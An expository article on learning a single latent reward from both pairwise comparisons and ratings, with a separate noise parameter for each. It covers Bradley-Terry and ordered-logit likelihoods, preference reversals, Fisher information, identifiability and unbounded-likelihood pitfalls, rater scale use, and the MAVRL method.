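# Learning rewards from choices and ratings with a separate noise parameter for each

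## Comparisons, ratings and the reward behind them

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's judgements to infer a number for how good each item is. An item may be a chatbot's answer, a robot's path across a room or a job applicant. Judgements come in several forms, called feedback modes. In a comparison, a person says which of two items is better. In a rating, a person scores a single item on a scale. Some methods learn one set of values from both modes and give each mode its own noise parameter, a number for how much random error its answers contain. These methods assume that comparisons and ratings reflect the same underlying values, which experiments in psychology and economics going back to 1971 give some reason to doubt.

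In one of the experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), a student judged two bets played for points. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25 in 36 chance of losing 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1 in 36 chance of losing 100. Both bets pay about 385 points on average. Asked three times which bet he would rather play, he picked B every time. He also named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, three times per bet. He named 400 points for B every time, and 500, then 650, then 550 for A.

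So he preferred B but put a higher price on A. In the interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, Sarah Lichtenstein showed him how he could lose points this way. She would sell him A for 550 points, swap it for B, and buy B back for 401. She would then be 149 points ahead and could start again. He saw the problem and said he might change something, but he could not find an answer he was willing to give up. A price of 399 for A would not match what the bet was worth to him, and he would still rather play B.

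### One latent reward, two kinds of answer

The usual way to connect comparisons and ratings is to assume that each item has a latent reward, a single unobserved number r that underlies every judgement of it. A person's answers depend on r and on chance. A likelihood is a formula that gives the probability of those answers for any proposed values of r. Fitting the model means looking for the rewards that make the answers probable.

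For comparisons the standard likelihood is the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the item with the higher reward. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1. The person picks A with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.88 at β = 2. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 1. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward gap, so the value of β can't be interpreted until the units of reward are fixed.

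The formula also depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every item's reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, deal with this by adopting the convention that the rewards sum to zero.

For ratings the simplest likelihood is a straight line plus error:

y = a + b·r + error, where the error has standard deviation σ

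Here y is the score. The offset a and the slope b form the response mapping, the rule that turns reward into positions on the scale: a is the typical score of an item with zero reward, and b is the number of scale points that one unit of reward is worth. The number σ is the rating noise. (Real scales have a few steps and a top and a bottom, and models with cutpoints between the steps handle that better.)

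Comparisons and ratings will often conflict even when both reflect the same reward. With a reward gap of 1 again, b = 1, σ = 1 and normally distributed errors, A's rating exceeds B's by one point on average, but each rating has its own error, so A gets the higher score only 76% of the time. If the same person also compares the items with β = 1, they choose A 73% of the time. The comparison and the ratings then favour different items with probability 0.73 × 0.24 + 0.27 × 0.76, or about 38%. These conflicts are due to chance alone, so a single conflict is very weak evidence that the two modes reflect different rewards.

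The 38% is a useful point of comparison for data on AI feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for a language model's answers and, independently, comparisons of the same answers. Human annotators' ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs. This count includes ties: if two answers both scored 5 and the comparison favoured one of them, the pair counted as a disagreement. The ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of the pairs, which is about a third of the pairs in which neither was a tie. Random error alone could produce a rate like that.

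One of their examples suggests that more than random error may be involved. The model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question around the word "peeling", under strict rules about length and wording. Two of the three annotators who compared its attempts preferred the second, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". Three other annotators, who rated that attempt alone, gave it 2, 1 and 2, mostly for breaking the rules. The first attempt got 4, 4 and 5. These were different people, so tastes may explain some of the gap. But in their written reasons, the raters checked an answer against its instructions, while those who compared also looked for what set the two answers apart. If the same person shifts standards this way each time, the result is a systematic disagreement, meaning a difference between the rewards implied by the two modes that remains when each judgement is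 repeated and averaged.

### Why anyone would pool the two

Inferring rewards from people comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, such as an expert's demonstrations, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Early work assumed the expert made no mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers soon came to assume only that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and then moved from demonstrations to comparisons. Chatbot developers use the same idea when they train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, to fit people's comparisons under the Bradley-Terry rule.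 They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, so it learns to pursue the reward model's values even when they are wrong.

A pooled model fits one latent reward to comparisons and ratings together, which is useful because each provides information the other lacks. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they can't distinguish a set of ten excellent answers from a set of ten poor ones. Ratings carry information about the overall level, but they are coarse. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity* that ratings can also saturate. When many of the best items have the maximum score, ratings can no longer rank them.

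Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, apply this to picking the best few candidates from a large pool. A hundred candidates make 4,950 possible pairs, and comparing the two worst is nearly useless, however clear the result. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings give a rough picture of who is good, and comparisons can then separate the close contenders at the top. In simulations, Fageot and colleagues found that combining ratings and comparisons beat using either alone on the same budget in a setting where the order of the top items mattered most and the method directed comparisons towards those items.

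Whether ratings are quicker and easier to give than comparisons depends on the task. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on people's ratings of single stretches of behaviour, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites their work as evidence that rating takes less mental effort than stating preferences. But Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that direct scores were slower and noisier than comparisons in all seven tasks they ran on a crowdsourcing site. In one task, people who estimated the distances between cities took a median of 305 seconds, and the order implied by their numbers was wrong 46% of the time. People who only said which distance was longer took 84 seconds and were wrong 17% of the time. Some of the time difference may come from the design,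 since the comparison version grouped the questions into pairs and so probably needed fewer answers. Estimating an exact distance is also harder than giving a thumbs-up.

Direct comparisons were more accurate than comparisons worked out from people's scores. If people compared two items by privately scoring each one and checking which score was higher, direct comparisons should have been no more accurate, so Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare by scoring first. A common reward is still possible, since two different mental processes could lead to the same values with different amounts of error. But the finding does mean that the common reward is a hypothesis about people that could be false.

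### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalised the hypothesis in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They proposed treating many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends to pick options with higher reward. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer specifies the options the person had (the choice set) and a grounding function ψ that maps each option to something the robot could do. The probability that the person picks option c is then proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))).

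For a comparison, the choice set is the two behaviours shown, the grounding function leaves them unchanged, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With an off switch, a person watching a robot can press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing maps to the rest of the planned path. A press is therefore a comparison between two paths, from which the robot can learn that its plan was bad. Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment similarly. Praise maps to what the robot did and punishment to what the person had expected it to do, because studies have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations.

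Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, giving each piece of feedback its own coefficient β_i. This is valid only if the pieces are independent given the reward. More importantly here, the same r appears in every factor. This is the common-reward assumption, under which every feedback mode reflects the same latent reward, apart from its response mapping and random error. Once a designer has fixed the choice sets and grounding functions, only the β_i can account for any remaining difference between modes.

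Scores from 1 to 5 are not in their list of feedback types, and they fit the scheme awkwardly because someone who gives a mediocre film a 3 has not picked 3 as the most rewarding number. Methods that use ratings therefore tend to give them a separate formula. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) fits scores from 1 to 10 by squared error, which amounts to the straight-line likelihood with a = 0 and b = 1. It trains a reward model on each type of feedback, then combines the models. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops at once, with a likelihood for each.

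Jeon and colleagues do not expect their scheme to cover all feedback. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic had designed pairs of bets to bring out conflicts between people's choices and the prices they set. Each pair contained a P-bet, which offers a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, which offers a low or middling chance of a large one. In one pair, the P-bet gave a 99% chance to win $4 and the $-bet gave a 33% chance to win $16. Both carried small losses otherwise, and their average payoffs were almost equal. The student's Bet A was a $-bet and his Bet B was a P-bet.

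The price a person gives a bet is meant to be its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as the bet. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) explains that, under most conventional theories of decision, a person who prefers one bet will both choose it and give it the higher certainty equivalent. A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one option over another but gives the other the higher price or rating. In the classic pattern, many people choose the P-bet (a high chance of a modest prize) but put a higher price on the $-bet (a low chance of a larger prize), and few do the opposite.

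| Experiment | People | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real payoffs | 14 | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The percentages are shares of all the pairs people judged. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the $-bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet, and 144 never made the opposite reversal. The effect was weaker when people gave buying prices, apparently because they overprice $-bets much less when buying than when selling. Real payoffs and long, careful instructions did not remove it. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals again among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger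 incentives and stricter controls to make the effect disappear or at least shrink, but in 1979 they reported that it persisted.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the two tasks lead people to weigh the same facts differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it down for the odds, usually by too little. This inflates the price of the $-bet. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. The result may not extend to ratings, because in their earlier work ratings of attractiveness followed the probabilities, as choices did, and only prices differed. The same straight-line formula can describe a price or a rating, since each puts one number on one item. But the 1971 data show only that two ways of asking for a preference can disagree in a consistent direction, not that ratings contradict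 choices. Whether a particular rating scale disagrees with choices has to be tested on that scale.

A model with one latent reward and a noise parameter for each mode can roughly reproduce data like these. Suppose that the $-bet has a slightly higher reward, that people price bets almost without error, and that β for choices is 0. People will then choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher half the time, and will almost never do the opposite. These rates are not far from the observed 42.5% and 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected a simple error model like this one, and economists have since built richer ones, but the rough fit shows how easily a noise parameter can account for the conflict between choices and prices.

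Yet the student did not choose at random, since he picked the same bet all three times. In the first experiment, people also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 for "slight" to 4 for "very strong". Those who chose the P-bet averaged 3.10 when they later priced the $-bet higher and 3.06 when they did not. A β near 0 would poorly describe people who felt that sure. When choices and ratings conflict, a separate noise parameter for each mode might account for the conflict, or it might hide the fact that the two modes measure different things.

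## What a separate noise parameter does in a pooled model

Whether a noise parameter explains a conflict or hides one depends on what it does inside the formula that a pooled model maximises. That formula is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the likelihood of all the answers. If the answers are independent given the rewards, every comparison and every rating adds a term of its own:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(winner over loser) − Σ [ log σ + (y − a − b·r)² / (2σ²) ] + constant

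The left sum runs over the comparisons and uses the Bradley-Terry probability, which contains β. The right sum runs over the ratings. A fitting program searches for the rewards, and usually also the values of β, σ, a and b, that maximize the total.

### Weights on two datasets

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a single reward (its gradient) shows how each answer moves the estimate. For item A the slope is

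Σ β(z − p) + Σ (b/σ²)(y − a − b·r_A)

Here z is 1 if A won the comparison and 0 if it lost, and p is the model's probability that A would win. Each answer contributes the difference between the observed and predicted results, multiplied by a weight of β for a comparison or b/σ² for a rating. At the best-fitting rewards, the contributions to each item sum to zero.

Suppose the current estimate puts A one unit above B, and b = 1. A then loses a comparison with B and gets a rating one point higher than the model predicted. At β = 1, the lost comparison contributes −0.73. If σ is 1, the rating contributes +1, so the estimate for A goes up. If σ is 2, the same rating contributes only +0.25, so the estimate goes down.

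β is not purely a weight, because it also affects the predicted probability p. But for two items with nearly equal rewards, a comparison works roughly like a reading of the reward gap with variance 4/β². Halving β therefore cuts its weight to a quarter, as doubling σ does for a rating. At β = 0 the comparisons drop out altogether. The rough fit to Lichtenstein and Slovic's betting data used β = 0 for choices, so in that model the prices alone determined the rewards. At the other extreme, a judgement becomes a constraint that no quantity of ratings can override. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes this limit for demonstrations: as β grows without bound, the demonstrated path must be at least as good as any alternative.

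### What one answer is worth

Fisher information puts a number on an answer's value. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks, on average, around the true value. Its inverse is roughly the variance of a good estimate, so twice the information is worth twice the data. One comparison carries β²p(1 − p) about the reward gap between its two items. One rating of each item carries b²/(2σ²) between them, since the difference between two scores has variance 2σ². With a true gap of 1 and b = 1, the values are:

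| Evidence about the gap | Fisher information |
|---|---|
| One comparison, β = 1 | 0.197 |
| One comparison, β = 2 | 0.42 |
| One comparison, β = 5 | 0.17 |
| A pair of ratings, σ = 1 | 0.50 |
| A pair of ratings, σ = 2 | 0.125 |
| A pair of ratings, σ = 1, keeping only which score was higher | 0.26 |

With σ = 1, the pair of ratings gives about as much information as 2.5 comparisons at β = 1, or 1.2 at β = 2. With σ = 2, a single comparison at β = 1 gives more information than the pair. The information from a comparison drops at β = 5, even though that person makes fewer mistakes, because A wins more than 99% of the time and would do so for any larger gap too. The results therefore leave little doubt about which item is better but provide little information about the size of the gap.

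The last row matters because the easiest way to pool the two modes is to turn the ratings into comparisons. If A scored 5 and B scored 3, for instance, the rating becomes "A beat B". In the table's example, this discards nearly half the information. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves that, in its own model of ratings, keeping all the orderings and ties but dropping the rating levels always loses information.

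Rating a pair of items takes two answers, but in a larger set each rating helps to estimate the gap between its item and every other. If someone spreads the same number of answers evenly over many items, with typical gaps of about 1, each rating is worth roughly 2.5 comparisons. In a related result, Shah and colleagues (2015) prove that when answers are spread evenly, the errors from ratings and comparisons shrink at the same rate with more answers and grow at the same rate with more items. Which mode is better therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the rewards.

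How noisy ratings are relative to comparisons varies considerably between datasets. In *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019) fitted a pooled model much like this one to judgements of images and video. They replaced Bradley-Terry with Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve and gives similar results. Their parameter c is the ratio of rating noise to comparison noise. It was 1.5 for a set of compressed videos and 1.24 for one large image collection, so ratings were noisier there, but it was 0.8 for another image collection. On the crowdsourced data of Shah and colleagues, it ranged from 0.76 for guessing ages from photographs to 1.74 for judging the pitch of piano notes. These crowdsourced values are harder to interpret because, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note, c also reflects the number of ratings and comparisons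 collected.

A designer who takes a noise ratio from someone else's study is guessing, because even Shah and colleagues' figures changed between papers. For distances between cities, the error rate for scores was 46% in the 2014 paper and 20% in the 2015 paper. The 2015 paper also includes one task, judging advertising tag-lines, in which people's scores disagreed slightly less than their comparisons did.

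### One noise value for both modes

A model with a single shared noise value sets that ratio to 1. Suppose the comparisons in a dataset yield an estimate of a reward gap with variance 1, and the ratings yield an independent estimate with variance 9. The best weighted average gives the comparisons 90% of the weight and has variance 0.9. A model that treats the two as equally noisy gives each half the weight, and its average has variance 2.5, which is worse than the variance of 1 from the comparisons alone. In general, equal weighting is worse than using the better estimate alone once the other estimate's variance is more than three times as large.

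A wrong β can also bias the rewards, because comparisons and ratings share one reward and the wrong β makes them conflict. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the true β is 2, so that A wins 88% of the comparisons and is rated one point higher on average. A model that fixes both β and b at 1 needs a gap of 2 to match the comparisons but a gap of 1 to match the ratings. With equal numbers of comparisons and rating pairs, and σ = 1, the fitted gap is about 1.22. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not help, but fitting either β or b removes the error.

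Separate noise parameters improve on this, but fitting them does not guarantee a good result. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues pooled ratings and comparisons on the crowdsourced tasks, the typical error for city distances fell to 0.19, from 0.26 with ratings alone and 0.30 with comparisons alone. But for counting spelling mistakes, pooling gave an error of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for ratings alone. If the weights are right and both kinds of data reflect the same reward, extra data should not hurt on average. The worse result may be due to chance, since the tasks had only 10 to 25 items each, or the fitted weights or the model itself may have been wrong.

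### What the data can identify

Many different values of β fit the data equally well, so a fitted β is not evidence of how rational people are.

With comparisons alone, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 2 fit exactly as well as rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β = 1, because only the product of β and the reward gap matters. A low product might mean that people judge carelessly, or that the items hardly differ. Economists have the same problem with models of consumer choice. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out that "setting the scale to 1" means estimating only the product.

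Adding ratings does not fix the scale of the rewards. If we multiply every reward by some number k and divide both β and the rating slope b by k, then β times any reward gap and b times any reward stay the same, so every answer keeps its probability. Goldberger and Rudi give the equivalent result for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where multiplying the rewards and the approval threshold by a constant and dividing both precisions by it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

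Two quantities stay fixed under this rescaling. One is σ, which is in points on the rating scale. The other is β/b, which says how fast the odds of choosing an item rise with each extra point in its expected score. Their product, βσ/b, is the noise of the ratings relative to that of the comparisons. The most that a pooled model can learn about reliability is this relative precision. Even that has its meaning only if both modes report the same reward, since otherwise no common unit links a scale point to the odds of a choice. (For the same reason, a test for a common reward has to leave the relative scale free, or it would count a difference in units as a disagreement.)

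In practice, researchers fix the unit by convention. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues define one unit of quality as the gap at which 75% of observers pick the better image. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which introduces a dataset of compressed videos, adapts their method to Bradley-Terry and keeps the 75% rule. This amounts to setting β to about 1.10, whatever the viewers' reliability. If they had been half as reliable, β would still have been 1.10 and the quality scores would have spanned half the range. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) uses such a convention to merge four image collections. It holds the comparison noise fixed throughout and gives each set of ratings its own offset, slope and noise ratio, because the rating scales and the observers differed.

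Goldberger and Rudi fix the unit through a prior, an assumed distribution of rewards across the pool of items. If the prior has variance 1, a comparison precision of 1 on their scale means that comparing two random items gives the right order 80% of the time, and a precision of 0.5 means 70%. These percentages are easier to interpret than a bare β, but they depend on the pool, so the same evaluators would get the order right less often on a shortlist of items with nearly equal rewards.

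Comparisons also leave the zero point of reward undetermined, and if the items fall into groups that are never compared with each other, each group has its own undetermined zero point. All the rewards in one group can then move up or down together without changing the probability of any observed choice. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists a connected set of comparisons as a necessary condition for a global ranking. Ratings can connect the groups. The age-guessing comparisons fell into separate groups, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues could not put the groups on one scale until they added the ratings.

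### When the likelihood has no maximum

Sometimes a fit cannot determine even the relative precision. Suppose each item has just one rating, on a continuous scale, and a reward r that the program can set freely. The program can then make a + b·r equal each item's rating exactly. All the squared errors are then zero, and each rating contributes −log σ to the log-likelihood, a term that grows without limit as σ shrinks towards 0.

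The comparisons cannot stop σ from shrinking towards 0. Each comparison contributes the logarithm of a probability, which is at most 0, and setting β to 0 keeps it at −0.69 whatever the outcome. For 1,000 comparisons, that totals −693. With 100 rated items, each tenfold cut in σ adds 230 to the log-likelihood, so after four cuts it is higher than for any solution with σ = 1, even if the true σ is 1. The likelihood is unbounded, and the search moves towards a solution in which the ratings are noiseless and the comparisons have no effect on the rewards.

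Statisticians know this problem well. *Spread Divergence* (2018) gives the smallest example, a single observation from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2018) proves that the problem also affects simple neural networks that model data with normally distributed errors, and calls the solutions with infinite likelihood "very poor generative models". A reward network large enough to memorise every score has the same problem. If training stops before the collapse, the fitted σ depends partly on when it stopped.

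The likelihood can grow without bound when a model treats scores as continuous, because a probability density has no upper limit. Models with cutpoints give each possible score a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so their likelihood stays bounded, though the best fit may still have a σ close to 0.

Repeated ratings are the most direct remedy. If the same person gives an item a 3 and later a 4, no reward matches both scores, so σ cannot reach 0. But with m ratings per item and a free reward for each item, maximum likelihood applied to the ratings still underestimates σ², giving (m − 1)/m of its true value however many items there are. With two ratings per item, σ² is half its true value, so the ratings get twice the weight they should unless the analyst corrects for it.

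Some priors also help. A normal prior on the rewards fixes their unit but does not prevent the collapse, because rewards that match the scores exactly are still possible under it. The analyst must either use a prior that makes tiny values of σ improbable or average over the possible rewards instead of picking the best ones. Fageot and colleagues prove that their pooled model always has exactly one best estimate, but they fix the noise distributions in advance and estimate only the rewards and the neutral point of the rating scale. Their proof does not cover a version that also estimates σ.

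A reward function with few parameters also prevents the collapse. Fageot and colleagues allow the reward to be a weighted sum of an item's features. With ten features and a thousand items, such a function can match almost no set of scores exactly, so σ stays above 0. The remaining option is to set the noise levels outside the main fit, either with a calibration experiment or by checking predictions on held-out answers, as Shah and colleagues did for their comparison noise.

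The meaning of the fitted σ depends on which of these remedies is used. The spread of one person's repeated ratings of an item measures how much that person's answers vary between occasions. In a model with few parameters, σ also includes the reward function's errors. In a pooled model, it can include anything in the ratings that the comparisons do not share, so a stable difference between the two modes would look like noise.

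### Noise by mode and noise by person

Differences between people can also add to a mode's noise parameter. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues start by describing a score as the item's quality plus the rater's bias plus error. A harsh rater scores everything low, but this bias cancels in a comparison because the same person judges both items. The ratings' σ, but not β, therefore includes the spread of harshness across raters. If biases and individual errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the overall σ is 1.41, and the model gives half the proper weight to the difference between two scores from the same rater. So a σ that looks large beside the comparison noise does not necessarily mean that people are more confused when they rate.

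Goldberger and Rudi accept this as a simplification. They use one precision per mode for all evaluators and treat differences between people as noise. They then test their method on simulated evaluators who vary in accuracy and bias.

Research on annotator reliability usually uses one feedback mode and gives each person, rather than each mode, a noise parameter. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give every worker a β between −1 and 1. A worker at 1 follows the Bradley-Terry rule, one at 0 clicks at random, and one at −1 tends to pick the option with the lower reward. This model has the same rescaling problem, since doubling all the rewards and halving every worker's β leaves its predictions unchanged. Shejole and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards to a standard spread after each round of fitting.

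Shejole and colleagues tested their method on about 250,000 judgements in which 4,091 workers chose the older-looking of two faces. A plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly by true age, and their method 79.21%. The gain is tiny, probably because the dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the plain model's performance dropped substantially and theirs dropped much less. On a smaller set of judgements about the difficulty of reading passages, their method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 69.6%. Individual noise parameters seem to help mainly when some workers are very bad.

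Unreliability can also be modeled without giving each person a β. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater follows the Bradley-Terry rule with some probability q and otherwise picks at random. A rater with q = 0.8 picks the worse item at least 10% of the time, however obvious the difference, whereas a rater with a low but positive β makes many mistakes on close pairs but almost none on very lopsided ones. Enough lopsided pairs will therefore show which model fits better, and rescaling the rewards cannot make the two models equivalent.

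All these models assume that everyone shares the same rewards. That is reasonable for age, which has a right answer. If people are choosing between chatbot replies, someone with unusual tastes will disagree with the majority and get a low β, and someone with opposite tastes will get a negative one, as a saboteur would. Hess and Rose show that differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in noise in ordinary choice data. A person who cares twice as much about both price and travel time makes the same choices as a person with half the noise. They argue that when a model with a random noise level for each person fits better, it does so because it allows a more flexible spread of tastes. They think researchers can separate the two by modeling the choices jointly with some other measurement of the same people. Repeated ratings might work, if people who rate consistently also choose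 consistently.

If one group of people compares items and another group rates them, researchers can't tell careless raters from a noisy rating scale. Shah and colleagues randomly assigned workers to one of these two modes, which makes the groups similar on average but leaves each person with answers in only one mode. If the same people work in both modes, a model can give each person a general level of reliability and add a single adjustment for the mode. For 100 people, that takes 101 noise parameters, compared with 200 if each person has a separate one in each mode. The smaller model assumes that switching from comparing to rating changes everyone's reliability by the same factor, which researchers can check with enough repeated answers from each person.

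## How a rating scale maps onto reward, and why that is not noise

A fitted σ can be large even if everyone answers consistently. The rating noise covers everything in the scores that the rewards and the response mapping don't explain, so a wrong response mapping makes consistent people look noisy.

### Error, scale use and order

If a person rates and compares the same items many times, some of the scores will change from one occasion to the next. These changes are random error, which averaging removes.

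The person may also have habits in using the scale, such as never going above 7 or giving a 6 where someone else would give an 8. Averaging doesn't remove these habits, but the averaged scores still put the items in the same order as the person's choices. A more serious problem arises if the person keeps scoring B above C but choosing C over B, because neither averaging nor relabelling the scores will make the ratings agree with the choices.

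Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) warn in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that even carefully trained participants can use a rating scale very differently, and that one participant's use of it can change from day to day. Their example is LIVE, a well-known image collection. Its makers gathered ratings in seven sessions, each with a single type of distortion, such as blur or noise. Each session produced its own scale, and realigning the scales took eight further experiments.

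An example with four items shows how differences in scale use affect σ. Suppose many comparisons have fixed the rewards of A, B, C and D at 1, 2, 3 and 4. On a ten-point scale, rater 1 gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8, and rater 2 gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both give exactly the same scores every time. Rater 1 doubles the reward, and rater 2 adds five to it. A model with a separate offset and slope for each rater recovers the same four rewards from either set of scores, with no error left over. A model that fits one line to both raters predicts 4, 5.5, 7 and 8.5, which misses every score and gives a σ of 1.37.

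Rater 3 gives 2, 6, 8 and 9. The order is right, but the steps shrink towards the top, so the best straight line leaves σ at 0.76, while a curve fits exactly. Rater 4 gives 2, 6, 4 and 8, which puts B above C, but chooses C over B like everyone else. The best straight line leaves σ at 1.34. An increasing curve lowers σ but can't remove it, because the curve has to score C at least as high as B, and the closest it can come to 6 and 4 is 5 for both.

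| Scores for A, B, C, D | σ, one straight line | σ, a line for each rater | σ, an increasing curve for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 3: 2, 6, 8, 9 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Rater 4: 2, 6, 4, 8 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

None of these raters makes any random errors. Yet a model with one straight line finds almost the same noise in raters 1 and 2, who agree completely about the order, as in rater 4, whose scores contradict their own choices. The size of σ gives no clue to which has happened. Better mappings remove the first kind of misfit and can't remove the second. (A line with a negative slope would not help rater 4 either, because it would put A above D.)

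Differences in how raters use the scale can also make the combined ratings reverse an order that every rater agrees on. If rater 1 scores only C and rater 2 scores only B, the data contain a 6 for C and a 7 for B, although both raters put C first. LIVE carried the same risk because it used separate sessions, and lenient scoring in one session could place every blurred image above every noisy one. To find out whether ratings and choices order items differently, an analyst has to compare scores from the same rater and session, or estimate each rater's mapping first.

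### Cutpoints between the scores

Most rating scales have a handful of steps, and people need not space them evenly. The usual model for such scores is the ordered logit, which Baur and colleagues use in MAVRL, their method for learning one reward from four kinds of feedback. In this model, a person forms an impression of an item, equal to its reward plus a random error, and reports the step that the impression falls into. The borders between the steps are the cutpoints. On a scale with K steps, the probability of score k is

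P(y = k) = F(ψ_k − r) − F(ψ_{k−1} − r)

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the cutpoints ψ_1 to ψ_{K−1} run from low to high, ψ_0 is minus infinity and ψ_K is plus infinity.

On a five-step scale with cutpoints at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an item with reward 0 gets a 4 or a 5 with probability 0.38, and an item with reward 1 does so with probability 0.62. Their average scores are 3.00 and 3.74, while items with rewards of 3 and 4 average 4.70 and 4.88. The same difference in reward raises the average score by 0.74 points in the middle of the scale and 0.18 near the top, so a straight line can't reproduce the relationship between reward and average score.

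Cutpoints can describe all the habits of raters 1 to 3. Raising every cutpoint describes a harsher rater, and spreading them apart describes a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale. Uneven gaps between cutpoints make the mapping from reward to rating nonlinear.

Of two items, the one with the higher reward has the higher average score wherever the cutpoints are, because the probability of a score above k, 1 − F(ψ_k − r), rises with r for every k. Under the Bradley-Terry rule with a positive β, that item also wins more than half of its comparisons with the other. A model that combines the two formulas with a common reward therefore predicts that a person whose average score is higher for B than for C will usually choose B over C. If that prediction fails, no positive β or set of cutpoints can make the model fit.

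The formula contains no σ because reward is measured in units of the error's spread. This fixes the noise level of the ratings, so β alone determines how precise the comparisons are relative to the ratings.

### One reward encoder for four kinds of feedback

In MAVRL, the items are stretches of behaviour in simulated worlds. The feedback includes comparisons, ratings, expert demonstrations, and stops, where a supervisor interrupts the agent. A single neural network, the reward encoder, takes a situation and an action and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the reward.

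Each training step starts with a batch containing every kind of feedback. The encoder gives a distribution over rewards for each moment of behaviour. The program draws one reward from each distribution and adds up the rewards along each stretch of behaviour. It puts these totals into the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons and the ordered logit for ratings. Demonstrations and stops also need a second network, which estimates the long-run value of each action. The program then adds up the log-likelihoods, subtracts penalties for departing from a standard normal prior and for inconsistency between the two networks, and adjusts both networks to increase the result. All the feedback trains the same encoder, and no part of the encoder is specific to one kind of feedback.

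Baur and colleagues present this as a way to avoid choosing by hand how much each kind of feedback should count. But the noise parameters act as weights, and the researchers fixed them in the main experiments. They used β = 5 for comparisons and the standard spread for rating error, both in the simulator that produced the feedback and in the model that learned from it. They say that a user could infer the noise parameters under a suitable prior, but they did not do this themselves. They also list the cutpoints among the parameters to be learned, although the algorithm they print updates only the two networks.

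The objective they write down also averages the log-likelihood within each kind of feedback before adding the kinds together. In the pooled log-likelihood of the previous section, every answer adds its own term, so 256 comparisons weigh four times as much as 64. Under the averaged objective they would weigh the same. (In one set of experiments the tuning included an option for importance weighting, which may correct this.)

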